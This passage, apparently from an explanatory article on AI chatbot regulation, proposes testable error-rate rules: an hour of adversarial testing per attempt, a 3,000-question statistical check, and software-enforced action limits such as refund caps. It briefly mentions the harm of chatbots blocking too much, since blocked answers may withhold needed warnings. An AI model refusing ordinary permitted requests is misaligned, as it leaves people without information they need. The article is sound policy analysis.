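- When a tester spends up to an hour trying to cause an error, at most one attempt in 100 may succeed.
- A named pharmacist reviews every reported error and can suspend the service.

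A company could test the first requirement with 3,000 independent questions. If the true error rate were above one in 1,000, the chance of finding no errors at all would be less than 5%:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Regulators may be reluctant to state in writing that some wrong doses are acceptable, but a rule that forbids them entirely doesn't eliminate them and gives a company no target to test against. California's law on companion chatbots, for instance, requires a protocol for preventing content about suicide but sets no error rate.

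Amer and colleagues also want rule makers to count the harm from blocking too much, because a blocked answer may contain a warning or remedy that someone needs. They argue that human reviewers need the information, time and authority to challenge a decision or change the rule, and that merely approving each output is not enough.

Guarantees about actions can sometimes be absolute. For example, a shop can promise that its chatbot will never issue a refund above $100 without an employee's approval, as long as every refund goes through software that enforces the limit.
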